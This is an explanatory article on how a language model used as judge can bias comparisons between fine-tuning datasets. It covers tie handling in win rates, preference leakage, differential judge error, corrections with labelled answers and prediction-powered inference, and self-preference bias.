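# How a model used as judge can distort comparisons between fine-tuning datasets, and how to check whether a reported gain is real

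## How fine-tuning datasets are compared with a model as judge

Fine-tuning is a second, much shorter round of training that fits a general language model to a purpose. The first round, pre-training, uses an enormous body of text and produces a model that can continue almost any passage. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model on a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good answers, until its own answers resemble them. A lot depends on the examples, so researchers often want to know which of two fine-tuning datasets is better. They commonly train a model on each, give both models the same new questions, and have another language model grade the answers. This method is quick and cheap, but it can favour one dataset for reasons that have little to do with better answers.

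Some fine-tuning datasets are made by hand. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes LIMA as 1,000 examples that people wrote or picked themselves. Many popular datasets are synthetic, meaning a language model wrote the answers. An OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 generated the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, and GPT-4 later produced an improved version, Alpaca-GPT4.

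A comparison of two synthetic datasets involves four models: two teachers, a base model and a judge. Suppose someone sends the same 10,000 everyday questions to the teachers, two language models from rival developers. Teacher A's answers make up dataset A, and Teacher B's make up dataset B. The base model has only been pre-trained. Fine-tuning one copy of it on dataset A produces Student A, and fine-tuning another copy on dataset B produces Student B. Both students then answer 500 new questions, and the judge grades their answers.

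Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) used almost exactly this design with three teachers in *Preference Leakage*. They drew 30,000 prompts from a public collection and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer all of them. They then trained two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each of the three datasets. They started from the base versions because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from some other model's answers.

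### Why a model does the grading

Most requests to a chat assistant have no single correct answer to check against. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference text, but two good explanations of the same thing may share very few. This is also true in technical fields. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (2026) rejects word overlap for evaluating explanations of faults in phone networks and uses model judges instead.

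People can grade such answers, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". The study needed 58 graders, mostly graduate students, to gather about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to 80 questions. Its results also gave researchers grounds for using a model as judge. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 85% of first-turn comparisons, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%.

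The 85% agreement figure is an average over pairs of models, some of them very unequal. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the comparisons by the gap between the two models, agreement ranged from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones (random guessing would give 50%). Two models fine-tuned from the same base tend to be close, so the 85% average probably overstates agreement in comparisons between fine-tuning datasets.

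### Scoring one answer, or choosing between two

Judges grade in two formats. In single-answer grading, the judge sees a question and one answer and returns a score, and the researcher averages the scores over all questions. The scale varies between studies. The three judges in the 5G study mark each answer correct (1) or incorrect (0), so each judge's average over 100 questions is the model's accuracy according to that judge. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 scores both the student model's answer and a reference answer from 1 to 10, and the paper reports the ratio of the two totals.

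In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues note that this scales poorly, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. They found that single-answer grading scales easily but can miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its scores are more likely to change with a different judge. Some studies combine the formats. In *D3* (2025), a study of how to select small training sets from large ones, the judge reads both answers together and scores each from 1 to 10, and the higher score wins.

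In pairwise comparison, the order of the answers is known to affect the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once in each order. Under Zheng and colleagues' strict rule, an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and a contradiction counts as a tie. The convention that Wang and colleagues describe is slightly more lenient and also counts one win and one tie as a win.

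The win rate is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge prefers one model's answer, and it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose the judge prefers Student A on 270 of the 500 questions, prefers Student B on 180, and calls 50 a tie. Student A's win rate is 54% of all comparisons, or 59% if each tie counts as half a win. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) drops ties, which would make the win rate 270 out of 450, or 60%.

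Studies of training data often report yet another figure, the winning score:

winning score = (wins − losses) / comparisons + 1

Here a score of 1 means the two models did equally well, and Student A gets 1.18. The winning score is always twice the win rate, with ties counted as half a win. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) uses this formula to compare a model trained on a selected tenth of a dataset with a model trained on all of it. On Alpaca-GPT4, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model, the model trained on the tenth scores 1.215, which the paper describes as an improvement of 21.5%. That score corresponds to a win rate of about 61%.

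Dropping ties can exaggerate the difference between two students. If the judge had called 455 of the 500 comparisons a tie, with 27 wins for Student A and 18 for Student B, the tie-free win rate would still be 60%. Counting each tie as half a win would give 50.9%, which is much fairer when the judge can hardly tell the students apart.

### What counts as a gain

The researcher wants to learn about the datasets, and the judge grades only the students. The link between the two is the gain: the difference in true performance that comes from training on one dataset rather than the other. If Q stands for how good a student's answers really are, then

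gain of A over B = Q(Student A) − Q(Student B)

provided that nothing except the dataset differs between the two students. For open-ended questions, Q is roughly what well-qualified human graders would conclude if they had all the time they wanted.

The gain is the causal effect of training a given base model on dataset A instead of dataset B. Both fine-tuned models must therefore start from the same base model and use the same recipe, meaning the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and every other training setting. *OpenDataArena* (2025), a public platform that has tested more than 120 datasets in over 600 training runs, fixes the base model, the recipe and the tests so that the dataset is the "sole variable".

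The number of examples also has to stay equal, but OpenDataArena lets it vary. Its datasets run from a few thousand examples to more than a hundred thousand, so a difference between two of them reflects both what the examples contain and how many there are. That may be fine for choosing which dataset to download, but it confounds a test of whether Teacher A writes better training answers than Teacher B. No one can guess the direction of the effect, because more data can help, hurt or do very little. In D3's experiments, a student trained on a random 5% of the Alpaca data was nearly as good as one trained on the full set, with a winning score of 0.97. For a random 5% of Alpaca-GPT4, the score was 0.90. The tenths that Han and Huang selected mostly beat the full datasets. It is safest to give both students the same number of examples, as D3 does for all the selection methods it compares, apart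 from the full-data baseline.

A higher score is weaker evidence of a real gain than it looks, because the score depends on the judge as well as the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) makes the point that replacing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. The real gain is a difference between the two fine-tuned models, so replacing the judge does not affect it.

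A gain is a difference between two students, so it can't be established from one student's score. If Student A averages 8.1 out of 10, Student B might average 8.1 as well. Showing that Student A beats the base model isn't enough either, because almost any reasonable set of examples will make a raw pre-trained model better at answering questions, and Student B probably beats it too. A judge can also score each student wrongly but get the difference between them right, for example by giving every answer one point too many.

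Because a score depends on its judge, researchers also like to use a second measure that needs no judge. The most common is multiple-choice accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly according to an answer key. MMLU, a set of exam questions across many academic subjects, is the best-known source of such questions.

A model judge and a multiple-choice test such as MMLU can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, one trained on 4.4 million tokens of Alpaca data and the other on 4.8 million tokens from a small selection of high-quality conversations (a token is a word or a piece of one). With GPT-4 as judge, the model trained on conversations led by 5.95 to 4.54 on a ten-point scale, but on MMLU the Alpaca model led by 40.1% to 37.3%. Zheng and colleagues took this as a sign that a few good conversations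 quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers, without adding much knowledge. They treated GPT-4's preferences as a fair approximation of people's. Someone less sure of GPT-4 would want to know how much of the 1.41-point lead came from style alone. MMLU can't show this, because multiple-choice questions don't test how well a model writes.

### Inflated, hidden, reversed

If patient human experts would prefer Student A's answers on the 500 questions 55% of the time, counting ties as half, then Dataset A is modestly better. The judge's figure of 59% correctly favors A but exaggerates its lead, putting it 9 percentage points above an even split instead of 5. The judge could also report 59% when the experts would split evenly and there is no gain at all. A judge biased the other way might report 50%, which hides the gain and leads the researcher to conclude that the choice of teacher makes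 no difference. A judge with a stronger bias in that direction might report 45%, which reverses the result and leads the researcher to use the worse dataset in production.

Inflated gains get most of the attention, perhaps because published papers tend to report wins. A gain that the judge misses rarely gets published, so nobody is likely to check it.

Changing the judge can reverse which dataset appears better. Li and colleagues compared two Mistral-7B models, one fine-tuned on data from GPT-4o and the other on data from Gemini 1.5, using the 805 questions in AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test. The model trained on GPT-4o's data won 55.1% of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but 36.8% when Gemini 1.5 was the judge. Each judge favoured the model trained on data it had generated, a pattern that Li and colleagues call preference leakage.

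### One model as both teacher and judge

Researchers often pick a judge that is connected to the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers, because the strongest model at the time looks like the best candidate for both roles. In 2023 that model was GPT-4. Wang and colleagues describe it as the usual judge in studies of data selection, and Li and colleagues found that three well-known tests with GPT-4 as judge all ranked models that had learned from the GPT series.

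The practice continues with newer models. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checks and normalises the answers in the training data, and later judges the students' answers when a plain comparison with the answer key fails. The instructions come from the model under training, so gpt-5-mini is not quite a teacher, but it does influence what every student learns. Luo and colleagues limit the distortion by applying it in the same way to every method they compare. Han and Huang similarly use GPT-4.1-mini to judge models trained on two datasets, one of which GPT-4 produced, but on that dataset both sides of each comparison learned from GPT-4's answers. The risk is greater in the invented example, because if the judge came from Teacher A's developer, only Student A would have learned from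 a model related to the judge.

Medical studies often take their judges from a single model family. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found GPT-family judges in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those used no judge from another family. The risk it describes comes from shared gaps in knowledge more than shared taste. If a judge has the same gaps as the model that wrote a clinical text, it will give high marks to the errors that neither can recognise.

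Some researchers now test whether a judge favours its own model family or the source of the training data. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write 4,000 coaching scenarios for dental hygiene students, trained small models on them, and included the closely related Claude Sonnet 5.5 among five judges. No judge met their criterion for either bias. They describe this only as "no bias detected", and no dental hygiene expert has yet graded the answers. An unrelated judge is also fairly easy to find. D3 trained its student models on data from OpenAI models and used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for pairwise comparisons.

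## When judge errors cancel, when they do not, and how labelled answers correct them

An unrelated judge still makes mistakes, but even many mistakes can leave a comparison between two students accurate if they affect both students' scores equally. If the judge instead overrates Student A by three points and underrates Student B by three, its average error is zero, but the measured gap between them is off by six.

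It helps to split a student's average score into three parts:

score = quality + severity + dataset-dependent error

Quality is Q from the previous section. Severity is how harsh or lenient the judge is with everybody. The third part is whatever the judge adds or takes away because of something the student picked up from its training data, such as a habit of writing long answers. Subtract one student's score from the other's, and severity drops out:

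score(A) − score(B) = gain + error(A) − error(B)

If the last two terms are equal, they cancel as well. If they differ, the remainder is differential judge error, meaning error whose rate or direction depends on which dataset the student learned from. Going from 500 test questions to 5,000 shrinks the random noise but doesn't remove this error, so the researcher gets a narrower error bar around a biased estimate.

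Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) describe an extreme case in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose a judge's answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the key for grading other models. Each of those models correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each extra correct answer contradicts the key and loses a mark, so the models are ranked in exactly the reverse order, however accurate the judge is. A dataset that teaches a student model things the judge doesn't know could be scored too low for the same reason.

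### A right-or-wrong example

Suppose the judge marks each answer right or wrong. It passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, whichever student wrote them. Student A is truly right on 60% of the questions and Student B on 50%. The judge reports

Student A: 0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 62%

Student B: 0.9 × 50% + 0.2 × 50% = 55%

Both scores are too high, and the 10-point gap has shrunk to 7. The judge has the same error rates for both students, but Student B gains 5 points and Student A only 2, because B gives more wrong answers that the judge can pass by mistake. When the error rates are identical, the true gap is always multiplied by the rate at which the judge passes right answers minus the rate at which it passes wrong ones, here 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The better student stays ahead as long as the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones.

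The judge distorts the comparison more when it passes a larger share of one student's wrong answers than of the other's. In every row below, the true gap is 10 points and the judge passes 90% of right answers.

| A's wrong answers passed | B's wrong answers passed | Score of A | Score of B | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 62% | 55% | +7 |
| 20% | 34% | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| 20% | 40% | 62% | 65% | −3 |
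| 35% | 20% | 68% | 55% | +13 |

A 14-point difference in leniency is enough to hide a 10-point gain, and a much smaller difference can hide a smaller gain. If Student A were right on 52% of the questions instead of 60%, a judge with the same error rates for both students would report a gap of 1.4 points. Passing an extra 2.8% of Student B's wrong answers would erase that gap, and few people would notice such a small difference by reading the verdicts.

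### Correcting a score with labelled answers

A researcher who knows how often the judge errs can undo the damage. The judge's sensitivity is the share of right answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If θ is the student's true accuracy, the judge passes

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

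observed rate = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Student A in the first row, this is (0.62 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.70, or 60%. For Student B it is 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%, which restores the full 10-point gap. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

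The two rates have to come from labelled answers, which both people and the judge have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how many labels this takes. Their confidence interval accounts for sampling error in both the labelled answers and the test questions. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that passes 30% of a student's answers, about 200 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, narrow the interval for that student's score to a total width of 10 points. The interval for the gap between two students' scores would be wider.

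The formula works for win rates too. In the previous section's hypothetical example, experts prefer Student A's answer 55% of the time, but the judge's win rate for Student A is 59%. Leaving ties aside, this would happen if the judge agreed with the experts on 85% of the questions where they prefer Student A but only 73% of those where they prefer Student B, since 0.85 × 55% + 0.27 × 45% is about 59%. Differential judge error here means that the judge's error rate depends on which student the experts prefer. A judge with the same error rate in both cases would pull the win rate towards 50%.

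### Why each student needs its own error rates

Labels are expensive, and estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every student would reduce the number needed. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. Under differential judge error, the verdict also depends on something else, so this condition fails.

Correcting one student's score with judge error rates measured on another student's answers can make the comparison less accurate than leaving both scores uncorrected. In the third row of the table, the judge passes 20% of Student A's wrong answers and 40% of Student B's. Suppose the researcher has labelled only Student A's answers and uses the rates from those labels for both students. Student A's corrected score is 60%, which is right. Student B's raw score of 65% becomes (0.65 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80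 − 1), or about 64%, but the true score is 50%. Student B, the worse student, leads by 3 points in the raw scores and by 4.3 points in the corrected ones. With Student B's own specificity of 60%, the formula gives (0.65 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1), which is the correct 50%.

When both students share one set of rates, the correction divides the reported gap by J. Because J is between 0 and 1, this makes the gap bigger without changing its sign.

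This also happens with real models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU that has an answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the right answer. In biology, Gemma scored 76.6% against the answer key and Qwen scored 71.8%, so Gemma was 4.8 points ahead. Mistral's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with Mistral's error rates on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19.

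Mistral had passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. It may have failed some of Gemma's because the letter was right but the reasoning was thin, as Fiedler's prompt instructed, but those failures distort a comparison of accuracy just as mistakes would. Giving each model its own rates removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Gemma's J was only 0.09, which means that Mistral's verdicts barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and no formula can get much out of such verdicts. The interval was so wide because the correction divides by J, and dividing by such a small number magnifies the noise in the labelled sample.

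Two students that share a base model may well be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, which come from different developers. But the students still differ in what they learned from their datasets, so it is risky to assume that the judge treats them the same.

Errors sometimes cancel by luck. On MMLU-Pro's law questions, Gemma's true lead over Qwen was 2.6 points, and the lead measured with Mistral as judge was 2.5. But J was below 0.2 for both models, so if Mistral's error rates had been identical for both, the measured lead would have shrunk to about half a point. It probably stayed close to the true lead because Mistral passed more of Gemma's wrong answers (72% in the labelled sample) than Qwen's (66%). In engineering, the lead measured with the same judge was 9.3 points, when the true lead was 1.2. One accurate comparison is therefore poor evidence that a judge's next comparison will be accurate.

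Corrections also transfer poorly between tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested maps that adjust a judge's stated confidence, across thirteen judges and eight kinds of task. A map fitted on one task had a harm rate of 0.34 on another, while a simple map fitted on just 16 labels from the new task had a harm rate of 0.09. A few labels from the comparison being made can be more useful than a large set from another task.

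*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers an alternative to the simple formula, a maximum-likelihood estimate that includes the judge's true and false positive rates and lets the judge's performance vary between groups of answers. In a comparison of datasets, each student's answers could form one group.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the error rates and measures the judge's average error directly. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, takes the judge's average over all the answers and adds the average error it finds in a labelled sample:

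corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on the labelled answers

In the reversed row of the table, the judge gives Student A 62% and Student B 65% on 500 questions. An expert marks 100 randomly chosen answers from each student. The judge passes 63 of Student A's 100 answers and the expert passes 61, so the correction is −2 points and Student A's score becomes 60%. The judge passes 66 of Student B's answers and the expert passes 51, so the correction is −15 points and Student B's score becomes 50%. Student A leads by 10 points again.

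Real samples rarely give results this exact, because of sampling error. If the two samples are independent, the 95% interval extends about 12 points either side of the corrected gap, so even a true 10-point gain could easily go undetected. Marking the same questions for both students usually narrows the interval, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

PPI works on any scale, including scores out of 10, and never divides by J, but its labelled sample must resemble the full set. Lee and colleagues show that PPI becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of correct answers than the full set, while the sensitivity and specificity formula still works if the judge's error rates are the same in both. Someone comparing two datasets can easily meet PPI's condition by drawing the labelled answers at random from the test itself.

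Fiedler found that a refined version, PPI++, performed well most consistently across four subjects. PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its marks are poor predictors of the human marks, so a useless judge does little damage. It still did poorly on the biology questions, where it correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval did not contain the true value.

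### A hidden gain in evalstats

Arawjo (2026) built PPI into a free Python package called evalstats. The paper, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives an example of a gain that the judge's scores hide. A student developer is making an app that gives users written feedback after each practice job interview, and adds about two dozen style rules to make the feedback plainer. A judge scores feedback on 60 sessions, written with and without the rules, on a scale up to 25. The feedback written with the rules scores 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval from −1.15 to 0.98, so the rules seem to have had no effect.

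The judge gives longer feedback higher scores, and the rules make the feedback shorter, but the developer doesn't know this. The developer draws 15 items per condition at random and marks them without knowing which version each piece of feedback came from. With those labels, evalstats estimates that the new version is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular bias.

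The style rules are real, but Arawjo simulated the data, setting the true gain at 1.5 points and adding a length bias that cancels almost all of it. The example shows that the method can recover a known gain, but not how often real judges' biases cancel one. Over 60 random draws, the average gain was 0.24 points according to the raw judge scores and 1.46 after correction. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the draws, so the result depends heavily on which 15 items the developer labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, and evalstats does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15.

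The example compares two prompts, but the arithmetic and Arawjo's rules for labelling would be the same for two students answering the same 60 questions. The researcher should draw the questions at random and have people mark both students' answers to each one. None of those answers should have been used to tune the judge's instructions. Otherwise the judge will look better on the labelled answers than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

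### How much labelling a judge can save

Anyone who has human labels could also report the results from those labels alone, without using the judge. In the PPI example above, the expert's 200 labels would have given an interval of about 14 points either way, and adding the judge's thousand verdicts narrowed it to 12.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on what any unbiased correction can save. They measure the factor by which a judge stretches the human labels, so that a factor of 2 makes 100 labels as precise as 200 would be without the judge. Even with unlimited free verdicts, the best possible factor is

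1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human marks. This follows from the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard limit on the precision of unbiased estimates. The other half of the proof shows that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human marks no more often than the graded model is right. The factor is then at most 2.

An example makes the second half easier to see. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge gives at least 10 wrong verdicts. If the judge catches 7 of the 10 wrong answers, the 3 it misses count as wrong verdicts, so it must also have failed at least 7 right answers. At most half of the answers it fails are therefore wrong, and this holds however many wrong answers it catches. For right-or-wrong marks, ρ² is J multiplied by the difference between the share of failed answers that are wrong and the share of passed answers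 that are wrong. If the judge is better than chance, J is at most 1 and that difference is at most one half here, so ρ² can't exceed one half.

The judge is usually much stronger than a small student, which loosens the limit. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the student, Dorner and colleagues' more general result allows a factor of up to 8. But in their MMLU experiments, with the judge's plain answers as the answer key, the factor exceeded 2 only when the flagship models of 2024 graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It never exceeded 2 when GPT-4 judged chat answers on MT-Bench.

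A judge saves especially little labelling when two students are close. If people prefer each student's answers equally often and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human graders 85% of the time on average, which would give a factor of 1.96. The 70% agreement they found for closely matched models would give 1.19, so a researcher with 100 labelled comparisons would gain the equivalent of 19 more at best. In that case ρ² is 0.16, and Arawjo advises against using a judge at all when ρ² is below 0.2.

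Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the sensitivity and specificity formula. Under their condition, a judge that is equally good at spotting right and wrong answers must be correct at least 85% of the time before using labels to correct it works better than using the labels alone. They tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two anonymous models' answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

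### Whether agreement with people is enough

Some practitioners worry much less about which model is the judge. *Can I use the same model for both the main task* (2025), an entry in Hamel Husain's FAQ on evaluating AI systems at hamel.dev, describes using one model for both the task and the grading as "usually fine", because the judge has a different and narrower job, typically a yes-or-no decision about one kind of fault. The judge's agreement with human labels is what matters, so the entry recommends measuring its true positive and true negative rates (sensitivity and specificity) on held-out labelled examples, and trying another model if those rates are poor.

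This is sensible advice for a company checking one product. It puts evidence about the judge's errors ahead of suspicion about its origins, and an unrelated judge with bad error rates is not useful. Comparing datasets requires more than acceptable overall error rates. In the second row of the table, where the gap vanishes, a researcher who pooled the labels from both students would find that the judge passes 90% of right answers and fails 72% of wrong ones. Those rates would reassure most people, even though the judge's scores hide a 10-point gain.

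A single agreement rate is even less informative. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with 85% agreement can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15. In that worst case, the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true gap is more than 30 points. To be sure of correctly ranking two models that are 2 points apart, a researcher would need agreement above 99% on each model. Real judges rarely reach this worst case, but the agreement rate can't rule it out.

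Arawjo shows how this goes wrong with real judges. Trained raters had scored 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six language models then scored the same essays. On a labelled sample, the panel's agreement with the raters was what researchers conventionally call "substantial" (kappa = 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But in an ordinary test on the panel's raw scores, the topics differed significantly (p = 0.0002), mainly because the panel overrated essays about being busy. With PPI and 30 labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

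Better agreement doesn't necessarily reduce false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which people usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with very little random noise measures its own bias very precisely.

A researcher can repair Husain's test by calculating the two rates separately for each student. If the rates match between students, it no longer matters much whether the judge is related to either one. But showing that they match takes many labels. A researcher would need about 150 wrong answers from each student to have an 80% chance of detecting that a judge passes 20% of one student's wrong answers and 34% of the other's. In the running example, that means labelling about 385 of Student A's 500 answers and 308 of Student B's. With only a few dozen labels, finding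 no significant difference is weak evidence that the rates match. On Fiedler's mathematics questions, the judges' J did not differ significantly between the two models, yet the shared correction turned Gemma's 0.3-point lead into an 8.9-point deficit under Mistral Large. It is safer to correct each student's score with its own labels than to test for a difference first and correct only if one turns up.

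In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found that model judges agreed well with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer correctly themselves. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models, most of them to difficult business and finance questions, and each answer got three verdicts. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa with the experts fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as a guide for choosing between two others.

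A judge's knowledge limits how well it can grade answers to factual questions, and this limit can affect two datasets unequally. If Dataset A teaches facts that the judge lacks, the judge may mark Student A's correct answers wrong. If the model used as judge also wrote Dataset B, Student B may have learned that model's misconceptions, and the judge may mark them correct.

Reference answers written by experts repaired most of the damage in Krumdick and colleagues' study. A small judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B could do better with them than GPT-4o did without them. References written by a model are less dependable. The researchers checked 40 GPT-4 references for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. Good references take time to produce, and each finance question with its answer took about an hour to write and verify. But unlike a label, which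 applies to one student's answer, a reference can be reused for every student that gets the same question.

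## When a model grades its own answers

A model that grades its own answers may show self-preference, a tendency to rate them higher than their quality warrants. But a strong model may also rank its own answers first because they are better, so measuring self-preference requires a separate estimate of answer quality.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the chance that a judge picks its own answer over a rival's as

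P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(δ + b)

Here δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bonus for its own text, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge's win rate would be σ(δ). The researchers estimated σ(δ) by having three unrelated models vote on the same pairs, then subtracted the panel's win rate from the judge's.

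In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B's win rate against Llama 3.1 70B was 52.3% with Qwen as judge, 50.0% with Llama as judge, and 54.5% with the panel as judge. Compared with the panel, Qwen if anything underrated its own answers, though a difference of 2.2 points on 500 questions may be chance. Llama's figure alone would have suggested that Qwen favored its own answers. The panel is also imperfect. In a check on 100 questions, it gave one model a win rate of 66% and human graders gave it 63%, but the panel and the humans agreed on only 74 of the individual comparisons.

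### How self-preference enters a comparison of datasets

Strictly speaking, self-preference can only arise when the judge's own text is among the answers. The clearest case is a student that grades itself, as in some self-training methods, where a model writes several answers, scores them, and trains on the ones it scored highest. If Student A grades both students, only Student A gets a self-preference bonus. If each student grades its own answers, both get one, and the comparison is fair only if the two bonuses are equal.

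The judge may also be the base model both students were fine-tuned from, most likely in its instruction-tuned version. Both students still write somewhat like it. The bonus cancels if they resemble it equally, but the student whose dataset is closer in style to the base model will probably resemble it more. Evidence on whether judges favor close relatives is mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large judges graded the work of smaller models from their own families. Compared with the other judges, Gemma raised its relative's win rate by 3.8 points and Llama raised its relative's by 2.6, while Qwen lowered its relative's by 2.8.

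Researchers also often include a strong model's raw answers, either as a ceiling or as a common opponent for both students. If that model is also the judge, the opponent gets the bonus. Suppose Student A should win 50% of its comparisons with the opponent and Student B 40%. With b = 1 in the opponent's favour, the formula gives 27% and 20%. Both students look much worse, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.

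The next section covers judges that are related to a student's teacher but wrote none of the graded answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies preference between model families separately from self-preference by never letting a judge score its own outputs.

### Recognition, predictability and shared belief

Two explanations of self-preference date from 2024 and rest on experiments with models that are now long out of date. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then showed each model pairs of summaries and asked, in separate prompts, which was better and which it had written.

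Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers also labelled summaries with the wrong source. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary was labelled as their own, but on the other the labels made no clear difference. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

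The rival explanation is that judges favour predictable text, and a model's own text is predictable to it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' judgements with human votes on conversations from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. That difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested, three of which slightly underrated their own answers.

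Wataoka and colleagues then measured perplexity, which is low when a model would have been likely to write the same words. Most of the six open models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity answer, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. For four of the six, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that authorship itself didn't matter to them. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias.

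If the judge favors its own answers because it recognizes them, the bonus should mostly go to text it wrote itself. If it favors them because it finds them predictable, a student can get part of the bonus from a dataset that teaches it to write like the judge, even if the judge has never seen the student's answers before.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested the role of recognition by disguising the judge's own answers. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. When a judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognising it and preferring it had a correlation of 0.63. Replacing two words of the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise it, and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong. The same edits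 had much less effect when judges compared two other models' answers, so damage to the answers can't explain most of the change.

But a more thorough rewrite, in which the judge paraphrased its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's style, made the judge favour its own wrong answers more than before. Mahbub and Feng argue that when the answers no longer differ in style, the judge picks the one it agrees with. Self-preference therefore comes from both style and agreement, and rewriting the answers can remove only the part that comes from style.

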